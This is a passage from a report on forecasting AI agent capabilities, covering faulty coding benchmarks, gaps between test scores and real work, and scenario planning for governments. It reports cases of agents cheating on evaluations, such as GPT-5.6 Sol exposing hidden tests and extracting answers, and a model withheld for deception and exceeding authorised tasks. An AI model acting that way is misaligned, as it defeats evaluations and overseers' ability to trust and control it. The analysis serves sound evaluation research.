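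About 16% of the benchmark's problems (82) are faulty, so an agent that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%. It failed about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82. Some of those passes probably came from memory. A strong agent can also guess hidden requirements from the style of the surrounding code, and the audit doesn't show how much memory and guessing each contributed.

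This somewhat reduces the value of Pimpale and colleagues' forecast that agents would reach 90% in about March 2026. The forecast was right about the score, but by then a rise in the score was weak evidence of better software engineering.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and more realistic. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By comparison, on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam that companies used to cite for chat models, Lee gives scores of 43.9% in 2020 and 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023.

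OpenAI's later audit of the replacement, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some faults make scores too low, as on the older benchmark, and others make them too high because weak tests let incomplete repairs pass. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 of the 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks (about 219) are broken, the model passes at least 75 broken ones.

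OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, so it isn't a neutral auditor, but it published examples of faulty problems from SWE-bench Verified that any programmer can check. The HAL team found a similar problem with CORE-Bench. When the team built that test, the best agents scored about 20%, and nobody noticed that the automatic grader sometimes rejected valid answers. The fault mattered only once agents were solving nearly all the other tasks. A forecaster extrapolating from the uncorrected scores could have mistaken the grader's errors for a limit on what agents could do.

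No single test has become the new standard. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades code changes by whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. On SWE-bench CLI, which tests changes that span several files, Snorkel AI lists Opus 5.5 first with 16.6%. Leading agents of 2026 scored 17%, 49% or 95% at software engineering, depending on the test.

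When tests change, forecasters also lose the history they need to draw a trend. And if a benchmark is useful for only eight months, it will no longer be useful when a forecast made a year ahead comes due. It is safer to ask about a group of tests, or an index to which new tests can be added.

### Agents that cheat on the test

Training can also teach an agent to pass the checker without doing the task. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior the checker accepts, so a trick that fools the checker earns the same reward as a correct solution.

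In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one case, the agent hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR concluded that its measurement of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating attempts.

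An agent might try ten long tasks, solve three honestly, cheat on four and fail at three. Its success rate is then 70% if cheating counts as success, 30% if it counts as failure, and 50% if the tester drops the four tasks where it cheated. None of these figures is clearly right, because the agent might have been able to solve some of those four tasks honestly.

METR believes the prompts in its scaffold can affect how often a model cheats, so rewording them could change the result again. If newer models cheat more than older ones, the problem also grows over the course of the trend, and a forecaster may mistake a change in behaviour for a change in ability.

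### Models that exist and models on sale

Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 because the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The reported problems were deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

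A forecaster who predicted in the summer that OpenAI would have such a model by October would have been right, but customers still could not buy it by then. Trends in coding scores would not have helped the forecaster predict that delay. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

If the horizon of the best internal model doubles every D months and companies release models L months after they are ready, then

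horizon on sale = internal horizon × 2^(−L/D)

If the horizon doubles every 4 months, products on sale that lag internal models by 2 months have 71% of the internal horizon, and products that lag by 6 months have 35%.

A change in the lag can also look like a change in the speed of progress. Suppose internal progress is steady, doubling every 4 months, but the lag grows from 2 months to 6 over half a year. Customers see only two months' worth of progress in that time, so the doubling time in the public record appears to be 12 months. If the lag then shrinks back to 2 months over the next half-year, customers see ten months' worth, and the doubling time appears to be 2.4 months. Release dates may account for part of the summer pause and autumn catch-up on Epoch AI's index in 2026.

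METR's chart is also delayed because METR publishes a model's horizon only once the model is public. A lot of time can also pass between starting a measurement and publishing it.

Customers may not get a released model's full ability. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual safeguards. Forecasts of what the model can do and what it will do for a paying customer could differ on the dangerous tasks that a security agency cares about.

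A regulator worried about AI speeding up its own development, or about an accident inside a company, needs a forecast of all the models that exist, including unreleased ones. Such a forecast is much harder to score than one about products on sale, because outsiders may not learn that a model existed until months later, if ever. Nearly all the forecasts with a known outcome concern public models, and a good record on those doesn't show that a forecaster will be accurate about unreleased ones.

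### Records that stay inside the companies

Showing that an agent is reliable takes far more trials than showing that it is capable. If an agent completes n tasks without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure, while METR's whole evaluation of a model is about 1,000 runs.

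A company with a popular agent may collect 3,000 tasks in minutes. It can also use its logs to measure how often customers stopped the agent, undid its changes or gave it the same job again. Those records would be better evidence than any benchmark of how dependable agents are, but they contain customers' private work and commercial secrets, and the company decides what to publish.

Even outside evaluators invited by a company face limits on what they can publish. METR's report on Anthropic included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so readers can't tell whether they would have drawn METR's conclusion from it. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol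 before publication.

Companies do release their own figures. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an automated "research intern" by that month. OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

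OpenAI chose the goal of building the intern, defined it and measured whether it had succeeded, which weakens the case for counting the intern as a prediction that came true on time. The announcement is decent evidence that agents inside the company improved a great deal, but poor evidence of how often they fail. If OpenAI reports on the 2028 goal in the same way, forecasters will need to agree in advance on what evidence from outside the company would show that the goal was met.

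### What products add to the evidence

Products also give forecasters evidence that benchmarks can't, such as usage and revenue. GO-Science points to the growth in ChatGPT's weekly users, from about 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025, and to revenues at OpenAI and Anthropic that multiplied each year. A firm that renews its contract for a coding agent has tried it on its own work and thought it worth the money. Price cuts and fashion can also raise sales, so revenue is better evidence that agents are useful than of exactly what they can do.

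Because companies sell their agents, other people can test them. The HAL team validated the much higher score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code in only three days. Public leaderboards now list the scaffold, effort setting and price beside each score, so a forecaster can compare results obtained under similar conditions. OpenAI followed its September figures with more in November. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers the use of agents relative to the cost of human labour, how researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run, and OpenAI's version of the capability index.

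The broad trends have also held up better than the problems with single tests might suggest. The long-run doubling time stayed the same when METR enlarged its task set, and ErnestScribbler's changes to the human times barely moved the trend. Averaging helps because a scaffold that happens to suit one model raises the trend line in one place, while a faulty task that another model fails lowers it elsewhere. Hardy and colleagues project the same benefit for rankings, with reliability across varied agent work rising from 0.44 to 0.75 when a fixed number of tasks is spread over nine benchmarks instead of one.

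But growth has been smooth without being constant. The long-run figure averages slower growth before 2024 with faster growth afterwards. Averaging also doesn't correct errors that shift every new model's results in the same direction, as cheating and leaked answers may do.

The trend in models is least helpful to someone who has to plan around one product. Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%. For a model to improve that much without a change of scaffold, it would have to gain about 7 points on Epoch's index if the benchmark were as steep as ARC-AGI, and about 20 if it were as gradual as WeirdML. At 14 points a year, that is six to seventeen months of progress. A forecast for a named agent a year from now could be wrong by that much because of the choice of scaffold alone, even if the forecaster predicted the trend in models exactly.

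## Whether test results carry over to real work

A forecaster can predict an agent's test score exactly and still not know how much of an office's work the agent will do. On a test, an agent might have to write a function that passes twenty checks, but a manager is more likely to ask why the company keeps paying its suppliers late, and no program can mark the answer to that. To answer it, someone has to decide what counts as late, find out which of two spreadsheets the finance team trusts, and ask a colleague about an exception agreed by phone last year.

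### What the tests leave out

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes five differences that METR's researchers listed between their tasks and real ones. A program scores every METR task, so the goal has to be precise. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. In METR's tasks, time and money are rarely scarce, a single mistake seldom ruins the job, and little changes unless the agent changes it.

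METR also rated its longer tasks on 16 such "messiness factors". On the messier half, no model in its 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. Today's models would do better. Messier tasks may also be longer, so length may explain some of the failures.

People work much faster when they know the background to a job. METR gave problems from its own code to its contractors and to the engineers who maintain that code, and the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. A task that takes a contractor 40 hours might therefore take an insider about 2 to 8 hours. An employer will compare the agent with the insider, but the agent starts with as little background as the contractor unless someone writes down what the insider knows.

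Some test tasks have answers on the internet. Witkin traced 35 of the task families that METR used and found that 11 consisted of tasks with public solutions, which a model may have seen in training. A company's own problems rarely have published solutions.

### Code that passes and code that people accept

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a study of agents' code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench. Maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into a software project's main version, would have rejected about half of them. A change can pass every test and still be hard to read, ignore the project's conventions, or fix a symptom but not its cause.

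The study is better evidence about first drafts than about what agents can do with feedback. A human developer whose change is rejected usually gets comments and tries again, and an agent could do the same. But someone has to spend time writing those comments, and test scores don't measure that time.

A stricter standard of success can greatly shorten a time horizon. Suppose maintainers reject half of the passing changes at every task length. An agent then can't produce acceptable code more than 50% of the time, however short the task. Its 50% horizon might be two hours on the tests, but it would have no 50% horizon for acceptable code. In practice, maintainers probably reject a smaller share of small changes, so the effect would be less extreme.

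METR's randomised trials of developer productivity also count the time developers spend instructing the agent and checking its work. In the early-2025 trial, AI slowed developers down by about 20%. In the follow-up, METR found that newer models probably speed developers up, but it now considers the design unreliable.

One reason is that some developers withheld the work on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose a developer has ten 4-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and does nothing for the rest. It saves 10 hours out of 40, or 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks where AI helps, the trial covers only the other six, on which AI saves 2 hours out of 24, or 8%.

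Developers also now run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. Someone who takes 2 hours per task by hand might start three agents together and have all three results after 3 hours. Each task takes an hour longer, but all three are finished in 3 hours instead of 6.

Because of these problems, forecasters can't estimate a trend from METR's two trials. The trials do show that agents went from slowing experts down to probably speeding them up within about a year, though the size of the change is unknown.

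### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

The most detailed evidence from real work comes from OpenAI, which published figures in November on the tasks its researchers delegate to agents. Between March and October, the share that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

These averages combine tasks with very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking training runs, but Udinmwen reports a 75% failure rate for complex inference coding. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, making a task about 20 times longer would cause a drop this large. A forecast for "research tasks" in general would therefore be of little use to a team that does only one of these kinds of work.

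OpenAI described its method in September, alongside an earlier set of results. An AI agent reads the records of each session, estimates how long a person would have needed and judges whether the work succeeded. OpenAI leaves out cases where the outcome is uncertain. If the agent judged 46 of 100 tasks successful and another 50 were left out, the true success rate could be anywhere from 31% to 64%. The uncertain cases probably also include much of the work that has no clear check, so these figures may share some of the tests' bias towards tidy tasks.

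Agents did better when people helped. OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before September involved at least one human intervention. Helping may take a researcher only a few minutes, but the researcher has to stay available, so a company can't treat those successes as work done without staff.

An agent can save time even if it fails more often than not. If a failed attempt leaves nothing useful, delegating saves time when

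c < p · t

where c is the time a person spends instructing the agent and checking its work, p is the agent's success rate, and t is the time the task takes by hand. For a 3-hour task with a 46% success rate, the limit is 83 minutes. With a 25% success rate it is 45 minutes. Researchers can often check a repaired script in less than that, but checking a subtle analysis may take nearly as long as doing it.

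This may explain why use has grown so fast among people whose agents still fail at most longer tasks. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. The Rundown AI reports that each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day. Running time doesn't show how much of the work was useful, though, and researchers complained about "AI slop".

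### Work that only people can judge

In METR's November tests, models failed to design a useful evaluation and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by the results and welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations.

The result on evaluation design would be more informative with a human comparison. METR's researchers might adopt only one in ten designs from experienced colleagues, in which case a handful of failures by a model is weak evidence that models are worse. If they would adopt most of their colleagues' designs, the models are far behind. The exercise with philosophical arguments included a human comparison, so it is firmer evidence of a gap.

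Similarly, OpenAI reports that high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what agents there wrote between January and August. When researchers interviewed for the November report discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

AI agents can make mathematical manuscripts easy to produce, but people still have to do some of the checking, even though a computer can check a formal proof. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large set of AI-produced results, many with formal versions. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

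### Naam's comparison

The writer Ramez Naam estimated the gap between test results and real work for the models that OpenAI and Google use internally. Naam converted the models' scores on Epoch's capability index into METR time horizons, then compared these with the length of task the models complete 80% of the time inside each company. The projected horizon was 33 times the actual one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

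A second comparison uses the most capable model available on 1 September from any company. Its projected 80% horizon was 26.7 hours, which Naam gives as 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 177 times the horizon inside Google. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The 12-minute figure is plausible. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two October success rates, placing each at the middle of its task-length range on a logarithmic scale, gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The 80% horizon is an extrapolation, since the rates come from tasks of two hours or more. The 50% horizon is more reliable because it lies close to the data, and it is about one-eighteenth of the 40 hours reported for the best public models on METR's tests.

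The gap is therefore large at both success rates. Naam records three objections, which affect the numbers in different ways.

The first objection is that the capability index might be a poor way to estimate a time horizon. This is a strong objection to the factors of 133 and 177. If success rates fall with task length as they did for GPT-5, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of about 146 hours, well above METR's 40. But the factor of 33 hardly depends on the index. By the same assumption, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 7 hours, which is 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

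Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google understate what the best agents do at work. If horizons double every four months, a six-month lead would multiply them by 2.8, and a factor of 33 would require a twenty-month lead. A lead also couldn't explain why OpenAI's models do much better on tests than on OpenAI's own work. Anthropic's agents may have a smaller gap between tests and work, but Anthropic has not published comparable figures.

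The third objection is the most damaging. Researchers sometimes give agents tasks that nobody could complete, such as fixing a fault that lies in someone else's system. Test designers try to remove such tasks. At an 80% success rate, even a modest share of them has a huge effect, because the agent has to make up for every impossible task by failing less often at the rest. With GPT-5's slope, the apparent horizon shrinks as follows:

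| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon divided by | 50% horizon divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 19% | 40 | 1.8 |
| 20% | no 80% horizon exists | 1.9 |

If 19% of the tasks were impossible, that alone would explain the whole factor of 33, but it would only reduce the 18-fold gap at a 50% success rate to about tenfold.

Differences in background knowledge could explain much of the remaining gap. METR's times come from contractors, or from estimates of how long someone similarly unfamiliar with the code would take. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time for a researcher who knows the code, its hours and METR's differ by a factor of perhaps 5 to 18. In that case, the agents may be about as capable at work as on the tests, and the longer horizon comes from timing slower people. Even so, a 40-hour horizon would not mean that an agent can do a week of an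 experienced employee's work.

Ratios of short horizons also exaggerate differences in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks get barely harder for agents as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, and both of Naam's company horizons fall in that range. If the same is true of research tasks, a small improvement could raise OpenAI's horizon from 12 minutes to 30 and cut the factor of 33 to about 13.

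The gap is real despite these objections, but its size is very uncertain. Planners can't assume that an agent with a 40-hour test horizon will do 40-hour jobs in an office, and the factor of 33 is too unreliable to use as a standard correction.

### Harder work for better agents

Success rates at work have a further problem, because people change what they delegate. When an agent improves, its users give it jobs that they used to keep for themselves. Here is how that could hide progress:

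| | Success at routine tasks | Success at hard tasks | Share of tasks that are hard | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 80% | 30% | 20% | 70% |
| Autumn | 90% | 45% | 60% | 63% |

The agent got better at both kinds of task, but its overall success rate fell by 7 points because the mix of tasks had changed since spring. With the spring mix, the rate would have risen to 81%. Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI does, removes only part of this effect, because one 3-hour task can be much harder than another.

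OpenAI reports that its researchers have been delegating longer and higher-level tasks, so its success rates may understate how much the agents improved. But researchers also now use agents far more to monitor training runs, which agents do well, and they may have learned not to give agents jobs they fail at. Either change would raise the success rate even if the model had not improved.

### A constant gap or a widening one

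A gap between tests and work doesn't by itself make a growth forecast wrong. If the horizon at work is always one-eighteenth of the horizon on tests, both double at the same rate and the work horizon simply arrives later. The delay is

delay = D · log₂ k

where D is the doubling time and k is the ratio of the test horizon to the work horizon. With a doubling time of four months, an 18-fold gap is a delay of about 17 months, and even Naam's 33-fold gap is a delay of only 20.

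A widening gap means that agents improve more slowly at work than on tests. After t months, the ratio is

k(t) = k₀ · 2^(t/D − t/W)

where k₀ is the ratio at the start, D is the doubling time on tests and W is the doubling time at work. When W equals D, the ratio stays the same. If tests double every 4 months and work every 8, the ratio itself doubles every 8 months.

Naam argues that the gap is growing all the time. OpenAI's success rates partly support this. Fitting a curve to the March figures as well as the October ones gives:

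| Horizon at OpenAI | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

METR's latest doubling time on tests is 3.6 months. At 50% success, the gap between test results and real work seems to have widened by a factor of about 1.5 in seven months. Changes in the mix of tasks could easily explain that increase. At 80% success, the gap widened about threefold. Agents became much better at long tasks, but the curves suggest they hardly became more reliable at short ones.

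If a fixed share of jobs fails however good the agent is, because the tasks are impossible or the agent lacks background information, the 80% horizon will stall while the 50% horizon keeps growing. The gap between test results and real work would then widen for a company that wants dependable work and stay roughly constant for one that can tolerate failures. The 80% figures depend on extending the curves down to tasks much shorter than the ones measured, so they are weak evidence of how fast reliability is improving.

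Witkin gives another reason the gap might widen, which is that knowing the background may save more time on long tasks than on short ones. The contractors' times would then be most inflated for the longest tasks. Suppose the test horizon rises from 1 hour to 32 hours in twenty months, doubling every 4 months. If an insider is twice as fast at the 1-hour tasks and eight times as fast at the 32-hour ones, the horizon in insider time rises from 30 minutes to 4 hours, doubling every 6.7 months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether the strongest people did the hardest tasks, a bias that would work in the opposite direction.

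For a government, the difference can decide whether a programme is late. Start with a work horizon of 2.2 hours at 50% success in October 2026, and suppose that test horizons double every 4 months:

| Doubling time at work | Work horizon after 1 year | After 2 years | Test horizon ÷ work horizon after 2 years | Work horizon reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (constant gap) | 18 hours | 142 hours | 18 | March 2028 |
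| 5 months | 12 hours | 62 hours | 41 | July 2028 |
| 8 months | 6 hours | 18 hours | 144 | July 2029 |
| 12 months | 4 hours | 9 hours | 288 | December 2030 |

A labour ministry might want a retraining scheme in place before agents can do half of all week-long jobs. If the scheme takes two years to build and the ministry starts in December 2026, it will be ready in December 2028. That will be nine months late if the gap between test results and real work stays constant, but two years early if the work horizon doubles every 12 months. If it is early, the ministry will have trained people for a job market that doesn't exist yet.

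A security agency should apply a smaller correction to test results, because breaking into a computer is much closer to an automatically checked test than a week of office work is. An attacker who uses an agent can see whether it got in and doesn't need its code to be readable.

### Data that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from testing each new agent on the same real work. A company could save a few hundred tasks that its staff delegated in one month, along with the original files and instructions, and run each new model on them. Later changes in what staff delegate would then not affect the results. The company would also have to keep those tasks out of its training data.

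People who know the background should attempt a sample of the same tasks. Their times would make task lengths in the tests and the real work comparable, and their failures would show roughly how many tasks are impossible. Agents' success rates on tasks of a few minutes would also help, because if agents finish 95% of those tasks, at most 5% of them can be impossible.

Maintainers could review code changes from old and new models without knowing which model wrote them. If they reject half of the changes that pass the tests from a 2025 model and half from a 2026 model, the amount of acceptable code is rising in proportion to test scores. If they reject a larger share from the newer model, that would mean training has improved agents more at passing tests than at writing code people want.

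Several companies would need to publish the same measurements. Naam calls on Anthropic in particular to match OpenAI's disclosures. METR's heavily redacted report doesn't provide the missing measurements.

Tracking agents on a fixed set of work tasks could show fairly soon whether the gap between test and work horizons is constant. OpenAI's agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October 2026. By April 2027, that rate should reach about 52% if the gap is constant and horizons double every 4 months, or about 43% if the horizon at work doubles only every 8 months. A sample of 1,000 tasks, with a margin of error of about 3 points, could distinguish these two rates. The margin for 50 tasks, the smallest sample OpenAI plotted in September, is about 14 points, which is too wide.

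## Testing policies against several possible futures

Some decisions have to be made before that evidence exists. A ministry that needs two years to build a retraining scheme must choose a starting date while its advisers still disagree about how fast agents will improve at real work. It can compare its options by checking how each would turn out under every rate of improvement the advisers consider plausible.

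### Risk and deep uncertainty

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) uses "deep uncertainty" for cases where the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how likely future events are or which model best links actions to consequences. A fire insurer faces risk rather than deep uncertainty. It doesn't know which houses will burn, but it has decades of records, and its analysts roughly agree on how many will.

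The AI Futures Project's forecasters and the experts on the LEAP panel disagree about what AI will be able to do in 2030. Their forecasts of when AI will be able to do nearly all white-collar work differ by more than a decade. Averaging the two would give a date that neither group believes, and would hide their disagreement about whether AI will keep speeding up its own development.

More data can resolve some of the uncertainty in forecasts of the next year, although GO-Science argues that it can't resolve uncertainty of this kind. November's measurement of time horizons, for example, nearly ruled out a plateau at the level of late 2025. The uncertainty in a forecast for next summer is fairly close to ordinary risk, unlike the uncertainty in a forecast for 2030.

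### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

GO-Science first built its AI scenarios in 2023, with more than 70 experts, in four steps:

1. Choose the factors that matter most and are least certain. There were five: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics.
2. Describe two extreme but plausible outcomes for each factor in 2030. Two outcomes for each of five factors make 2⁵, or 32, combinations.
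3. Compare every outcome with every other and remove the combinations that don't make sense together. This left 13.
4. Have the experts vote for the most diverse and informative set. They picked five, which the team wrote up as full narratives.

The experts weren't voting on which futures were most likely, so nobody should read the final list as the five favourites.

For the June 2026 edition, GO-Science rewrote the scenarios and scored them from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, having separated job losses from adoption:

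| Uncertainty | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks |
| Distribution and access | A few companies and countries control the best systems | Many compete, and the best systems are affordable to all |
| Security | AI often evades control, and misuse is severe | AI acts as intended, and misuse is rarer and milder |
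| Adoption | Regular use, but in certain sectors and with little autonomy | Use throughout the economy, with a lot of autonomy |
| Labour displacement | AI mostly helps workers | AI mostly replaces workers |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry and conflict disrupt supply chains | Rivals agree on shared standards |

The ends of each scale are the limits of what GO-Science considers plausible for 2030. Even systems with a capability score of 1 would be well ahead of those on sale in mid-2026.

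### What the five scenarios contain

The scenarios follow three capability paths. On the slow path, AI in 2030 can do software tasks that take an expert days, but people are still better at strategy, negotiation and original ideas. On the middle path, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and finishes projects that could take a month or longer. On the fast path, automated AI research sets off rapid self-improvement, and AI outperforms experts at almost everything.

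| Scenario | Path | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slow | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slow | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Middle | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Middle | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Fast | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Two scenarios on the same path can differ greatly. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment remains stable. In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but only half of the workers it replaces find new jobs, and most of the profits go abroad.

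GO-Science deliberately assigns no likelihoods to its scenarios and assumes that the UK government does nothing new. If a scenario already included a government response, officials couldn't use it to compare responses. But this assumption probably makes some harms look worse than they would be, because a real government would react to mass unemployment well before 2030.

To test a policy, officials ask what would help or hinder it in each scenario. Suppose a tax office plans to sign a five-year contract for agents from one American company. In Open Frontier, cheap models with freely downloadable weights soon make the contract poor value. In Augmented Growth, a shortage of computing power may limit how many agents the office can run. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, and access may depend on foreign policy. In Take-Off, the agents may not be under anyone's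 control. A break clause, guaranteed capacity and staff who can still do the work by hand would each help in at least one of these scenarios, so the office can prepare without knowing which one is coming.

The five scenarios leave gaps. Six uncertainties with five possible scores each allow 15,625 combinations, and none of the five scenarios pairs high capability with low adoption. GO-Science accepts that this case is possible, and a labour ministry should add it because it would lead to far fewer job losses than the ministry would expect from the capability score.

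When the UK's health department adapted the scenarios, it instead assumed high capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This let it focus on how the health service would use advanced AI, but the exercise can't show what happens to a plan that relies on AI if progress slows.

### Four paths for capability alone

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) is narrower, covering what AI will be able to do but not jobs or geopolitics. It too assigns no probabilities to its four scenarios. The experts consulted mostly expected an outcome between the second and third, but all of them thought a wide range was plausible.

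| Scenario | Software task length at 50% success, mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | 24 days | Computer chips over five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Over a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

These are 24-hour days, so "2 days" means 48 hours of work, and "24 days" means 576 hours, or more than 14 working weeks.

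GO-Science has no equivalent of the first scenario, since even its slow path includes substantial progress. Hobbs and colleagues also describe variants in which abilities grow unevenly. In "Forgetful AI", systems reason well but can't retain anything new they learn on the job. Such a system might write an excellent report and still be a poor replacement for a caseworker who has to remember hundreds of families.

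Some of the numbers are already out of date. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and started from GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the 4-hour plateau the next month. By November 2026, the continuing path would have reached about 10 hours and the accelerating path about 11, but the reported figure was about 40. METR's change of tasks can hardly explain a fourfold difference.

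Progress could still stall, so a planner should keep that scenario but move the stall from 4 hours to 40. The date of the fastest scenario is even less certain because it assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a figure that Hobbs and colleagues call relatively arbitrary. The scenario would arrive in 2027 if the figure were 30%, and in 2034 if it were 3%.

### Running many futures to find where a plan fails

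Four or five scenarios can easily miss the combination that would sink a particular plan. Robust decision making starts from the plan and searches for that combination. Lempert and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Agree on the goals, the options and the uncertainties.
2. Use a computer model to simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of futures.
3. Find out what the futures in which it fails have in common.
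4. Amend the plan, compare the costs of the versions, and repeat.

The researchers used the method to test a 2005 water plan for a fast-growing part of Southern California. The plan relied on much more groundwater and recycled water, and it did not account for climate change. They ran it through 200 futures, and in about 120 of them it failed, meaning that costs came out at least 20% above the original best estimate.

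Three of the six uncertain factors explained most of the failures, but only when they occurred together: at least 10% less rain and snow, less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water. The water agency then tested a version of the plan that kept the same first steps but checked the gap between supply and demand every five years and acted if it grew too large. That version failed in about 30 futures. The agency chose to add more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which reduced the failures to 25. Doing everything at once would have removed almost all of them but would have been much harder to carry out.

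We can apply the same steps on a small scale to the retraining scheme, which has to be ready before agents can do half of all 40-hour jobs. The estimate of 2.2 hours for the work horizon in October 2026 could be too high or too low by a factor of two, so we use starting values of 1.1, 2.2 and 4.4 hours. Combining these with five possible doubling times gives 15 futures. The table shows how many months after October 2026 the work horizon reaches 40 hours in each one.

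| Doubling time at work | Starting from 1.1 hours | From 2.2 hours | From 4.4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 21 | 17 | 13 |
| 6 months | 31 | 25 | 19 |
| 8 months | 41 | 33 | 25 |
| 10 months | 52 | 42 | 32 |
| 12 months | 62 | 50 | 38 |

A two-year scheme started in December 2026 will be ready after 26 months, which is too late in six of the 15 futures. If the doubling time is 10 months or more, the scheme will be ready in time whatever the starting point. The ministry's advisers can therefore stop arguing about whether the doubling time is 10 or 12 months and concentrate on whether it is below 8.

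If the scheme took only one year to build, it would be late in just one future, but it would sit unused for more than a year in nine others. A cheaper change is to pass the legislation and design the courses now, and hire the trainers later.

Nobody has said how likely each future is, so six out of 15 does not mean a 40% chance of being late. The same goes for the 120 out of 200 in California.

### A choice between three policies

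Once the ministry knows how its options perform, it still has to choose one. For example, a government deciding how to regulate agents can wait, impose a strict rule now, or pass a rule that tightens on a trigger. A trigger is an observable sign, agreed in advance, that sets off a stated action. The losses below are invented, and combine the harm from agents with the cost of the rule.

| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Fast progress |
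|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Strict rule now | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Rule that tightens on a trigger | 1 | 3 | 9 |

No policy is best in every future. One way to choose is by regret, which is the loss from a policy minus the smallest loss in the same future. Under fast progress, a government that waited would have a loss of 20, and the smallest loss is 6, so its regret would be 20 − 6 = 14.

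| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 3 | 14 | 14 |
| Strict rule now | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Rule that tightens on a trigger | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The trigger rule has the smallest maximum regret. Its result is never more than 3 worse than the best the government could have achieved with hindsight.

Expected value can give a different answer. Suppose the government's advisers put the probabilities at 0.90 for slow progress, 0.08 for continued progress and 0.02 for fast progress. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding up gives:

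- Wait: 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 6 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.88
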